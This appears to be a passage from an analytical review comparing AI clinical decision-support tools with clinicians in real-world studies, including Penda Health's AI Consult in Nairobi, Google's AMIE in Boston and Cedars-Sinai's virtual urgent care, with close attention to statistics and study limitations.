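Mwaniki and colleagues selected 507 cases from a collection of cases that Kenyan nurses had written about situations in their own clinics. Fifty-one doctors answered by hand, as if advising the nurse, and five LLMs answered the same cases. Six Kenyan family physicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them.

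| Quality (5 is best) | Doctors | The five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Would do little harm if followed | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Contains nothing irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

Every LLM led the doctors by more than a point on six of the eleven qualities. The objection to the NEJM case records applies less to these cases, because they describe problems that Kenyan nurses face. But they don't match the mix of patients in an ordinary week, since the researchers took up to 46 cases from each of twelve categories, including critical care and palliative care.

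The comparison favoured the LLMs in several ways. Their prompt told them to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines, while the doctors had to give practical advice to a nurse. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the LLMs' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A short answer can reasonably leave out what a trained nurse already knows, but it loses marks for omissions. Mwaniki and colleagues say they didn't design the two tasks to be equivalent. More than half of the doctors also had less than a year's experience, although the researchers say this is typical of the doctors who support nurses in Kenyan public clinics. The raters also often disagreed.

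Even after allowing generously for all this, the vignettes suggest that an LLM could remind Kenyan clinicians of much that they leave out. The clinics in the next two studies employ clinical officers, who train for three years instead of completing a medical degree, so the LLM might have had even more to add there.

### Penda Health's rollout

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the electronic record to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the clinician fills it in. A green mark indicates no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can still reject its advice.

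Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from this period. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 of the visits, without knowing which officers had the tool, and marked errors in four parts of the care. The relative reductions below are published figures, and the error rates are calculated from them and the published number of visits needed to avoid one error. For diagnosis, the tool avoided one error every 18.1 visits, which lowered the error rate by 5.5 percentage points (1 ÷ 18.1). The published relative reduction is 16 per cent, so the error rate without the tool was about 35 per cent.

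| Part of the care | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22–41) | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 57% | 49% |

The reductions are real gains for a busy clinic, but the physicians still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where officers had the tool. Because the LLM outscored doctors so clearly on the vignettes, one might have expected it to prevent more errors. One reason it didn't is that its ratings often differed from the physicians' judgments. When its final rating of a treatment was green, the physicians still found an error a third of the time. The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as an error.

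Another reason is that officers ignored many of the alerts. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues for whom the LLM ran without showing its alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could easily be chance. Penda then coached the officers, appointed champions at each clinic and showed officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert dropped to about 20 per cent, against 40 per cent for officers without the tool. The 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors dates from this later period, so it came from the LLM and the management campaign together.

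Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

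Random assignment makes this a stronger study than the label "quality improvement" suggests. Its main weaknesses are that the physicians judged care from the notes alone, and that OpenAI funded the study and helped with the analysis.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same tool with a larger effort to follow up patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after three and fourteen days.

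The main outcome was treatment failure within fourteen days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Members of a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events counted, again without knowing which group the patient was in. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the AI.

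| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |
| Treatment started for newly found high blood pressure | 0.68 | 0.37–1.23 |

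The physicians rated the notes and plans clearly higher when officers had the tool, but the trial didn't establish any benefit to patients. The researchers estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.49. The interval's lower end is 0.55, so a halving is unlikely. A reduction of a quarter, like the one in the invented clinic used earlier to work out sample sizes, is well within the interval. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

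Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* why small effects are to be expected. Many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment, so better decisions can't change much for them. Other patients may benefit only after the trial's follow-up ends. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had sent him home and his cold had cleared up, a fourteen-day follow-up might have recorded a success.

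Two features of the trial could have hidden part of the benefit. Penda already had regular audits and staff feedback, which left less to improve than at a typical clinic. The trial also began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier rollout ended, in a network with little more than 100 clinical officers, so many officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues found that officers learned from it, because their first drafts set off fewer red alerts over time. Any such learning in the control group would narrow the difference between the groups.

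### How officers responded to the alerts

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent, and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified 72 per cent of the time.

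So most of the good advice reached patients only in part. This supports Emanuel and his co-authors' claim that clinicians override correct AI advice, but it doesn't show that patients would have done better with the AI alone. The LLM had only what the officer had typed, and the officer may have known that the patient couldn't afford the test or had already tried the drug. The panel physicians also worked from the record, so they would have missed the same reasons.

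The trial offered officers no extra coaching or incentives, unlike the second part of the rollout, because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to measure the tool's effect under routine conditions. The result is a fair estimate for a clinic that just switches the tool on, but it is probably too low for one that works hard to get staff to use it.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2 per cent) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). These raw counts make the AI look slightly worse:

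(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The numbers under the 102 and the 94 are the patients whose treatment didn't fail. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favors the AI, and Michigan Public's "23% decrease in treatment failures" comes from that ratio, but the counts show no such decrease.

The two figures can differ because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 saw one with it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw totals mix the effect of the AI with the effect of the clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how large this distortion can be.

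| Invented clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Sicker patients | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 160 of 4,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 90 of 5,000 (1.8%) | 168 of 5,000 (3.4%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but total failures are almost twice as high with the AI because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. The trial's statistical model avoids this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so that a few very busy officers with unusual results don't dominate the result.

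The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer in all their main analyses. The estimate favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. But the trial recorded only 196 failures, about twelve per clinic, and the overall estimate changes direction with the adjustment, so it shouldn't carry much weight either way. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. With so few failures, even a handful among the missing patients could shift the result.

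### Whether better notes inflated the ratings

In both Penda studies, physicians judged the quality of care from the notes, and the AI changed the notes as well as the care. Officers in the trial could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been rating GPT-4o's wording. In the earlier rollout, officers with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 for officers without it, and a fuller note makes the same decision easier to defend. Officers without the tool may also have done more than they wrote down, as Peabody and colleagues found with American physicians.

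Korom and colleagues also had LLMs rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7 per cent in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, may explain the difference, because the clinical officers had been writing notes with an LLM checking them. This is consistent with the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, in which physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement.

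Some of the improvement seems to have reached treatment. Patients in the trial's AI group spent an average of $0.15 less on antibiotics, out of about $3.85, and that saving doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. It also exceeded the LLM's running cost of $0.04 per patient. The trial's specific checks, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic, showed no clear difference, but they involved far fewer patients and could have missed a modest gain. The ratings probably overstate how much care improved, though the published data don't show by how much.

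### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Google's AMIE had outperformed primary care doctors in typed consultations with actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation by video link and never had to stop one. Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for analysis.

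Eight weeks later, three internists read each patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90 per cent). The diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients and in first place for 55. These are good results for a text-chat interview, because AMIE couldn't see the patients' records or examine anyone.

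AMIE's earlier lead over doctors did not recur in this comparison. Physicians who weren't told the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses similar in quality, and found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were. But they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

The clinicians had advantages over AMIE that the doctors in the earlier simulations lacked. They could examine the patient, read the medical record and talk instead of typing. They had also received AMIE's transcript, summary and list of diagnoses before the appointment, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had time to look at them. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with clinicians who often had AMIE's help. Clinicians who had never seen AMIE's list might have done worse, so the study may understate AMIE's lead. The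 researchers also cut the longer list in each pair, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one, so the extra suggestions received no credit.

The 90 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Some of those clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions first. AMIE was slightly more accurate on these patients than on those with a confirming test. The blinding was also imperfect. The raters guessed who had written a plan or list in 84 per cent of cases, and about 70 per cent of those guesses were right.

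With 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. The patients were also a selected group from a clinic that scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who didn't have a computer. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients.

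The study does add direct evidence that testing with simulated patients can make an AI look better than it would with real ones. Real patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, and the gap was most consistent on questions of trust. Fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential.

### Virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

The clearest case of an AI lead on real patients comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a video clinic in the United States. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits from the summer of 2024. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat. The AI then proposed a diagnosis and a plan, and a doctor saw the patient by video and made the final decision. The system, which is not an LLM, combines rules from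 clinical guidelines with several machine-learning models that its developer, K Health, trained on medical records.

In the urgent care study mentioned earlier, expert physicians rated 77 per cent of the AI's recommendations as optimal, against 67 per cent of the doctors' decisions. The AI's recommendation was better in 20.8 per cent of visits and the doctor's in 11.3 per cent, and the two scored equally in the rest. The AI did best on urinary symptoms, where the raters preferred it in 41 per cent of visits and the doctor in 9 per cent. The AI was better at following guidelines and spotting warning signs, while the doctors were better at adjusting to what patients told them during the call.

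This study directly measured a gap of about 10 points between the AI and doctors in practice, but it has three weaknesses. First, the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health's staff took part in the rating. Second, the doctors had access to the AI's advice, although they had to scroll down to find it. Third, the study covered only types of complaint on which the AI had already proved accurate.

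The researchers also left out 133 visits in which the AI was too unsure to give its usual advice. If it had been forced to answer, the doctors would have had to beat it by about 35 points on those visits to cancel its lead on the other 461:

461 × 10 ÷ 133 ≈ 35

That is a large margin, but these were the visits where the system couldn't determine whether the patient needed an emergency department, so the doctors' advantage there might well have been large. An AI that leaves uncertain cases to doctors is useful in practice, but the 10-point lead applies only to the cases it handled itself.

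### A certified tool, and a contrast from breast screening

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a trial of Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic tool built on an LLM. Eighty-two physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed complex rheumatology cases, first on their own and then with help from Prof. Valmed in one group and conventional search tools in the other.

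| | Accuracy before help | Accuracy with help | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Search tools | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed saved the doctors almost two minutes per case, which would matter more on a busy ward than in a study, but it made them no more accurate than searching did. Search alone added 11.7 points, in line with the 11 to 14 points it seems to add on the NEJM case records. If a trial had compared Prof. Valmed only with no help, the AI would have appeared responsible for a gain that an ordinary search engine could match. Yesil Science treats the result as evidence about real clinical work, but the doctors answered the same case before and after getting help, which suggests they were working on prepared cases rather than treating their own patients.

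Other trials have measured whether AI makes care run more smoothly. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues cite a study in which patients who gave their history to an LLM before seeing a specialist had more efficient consultations and felt their care was better coordinated. A diagnostic benchmark wouldn't predict these benefits.

In breast screening, by contrast, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden found better detection with AI (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual pair of radiologists, and raised no more false alarms.

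This is an easier setting for an AI than a general clinic. The software reads the same kind of image in practice as in testing, so nobody has to ask the right questions or type in findings first. The screening programme has one main question to answer about each woman and a fixed procedure for following up a suspicious scan. AI Consult had none of these advantages in Nairobi.

Even here, it was harder to show that women were healthier as a result. Cancers found between screening rounds, which are often more dangerous, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but chance could explain the difference. The trial compared radiologists working with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how well the AI would do alone.

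### Test results and clinic results

The table compares each study's result with what earlier tests suggested. "Partly" means clinicians did better with the AI, but by less than its lead on the test might suggest.

| Study | Test result | Clinic result | Reproduced? | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda rollout, Korom and colleagues | LLMs rated far above doctors on Kenyan vignettes | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Partly | Physicians judged care from notes that the AI had helped to shape |
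| Penda trial, Agweyu and colleagues | Same vignettes | Better-rated notes and plans; treatment failure 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55–1.08) | Partly in ratings, not shown in outcomes | Too few failures to detect a modest benefit |
| AMIE in Boston, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues | AMIE more accurate than doctors with actors | Similar quality; clinicians' plans more practical and better value | No | Clinicians had AMIE's transcript and could examine patients |
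| Cedars-Sinai, Zeltzer and colleagues | AI accurate on the chosen complaints | 77% of AI recommendations optimal, 67% of doctors' | Yes | Raters knew the source, and the AI sat out uncertain cases |
| Prof. Valmed, Yesil Science | LLMs score well on rheumatology exam questions | Faster, but no more accurate than with search tools | No | Probably prepared cases, not live patients |
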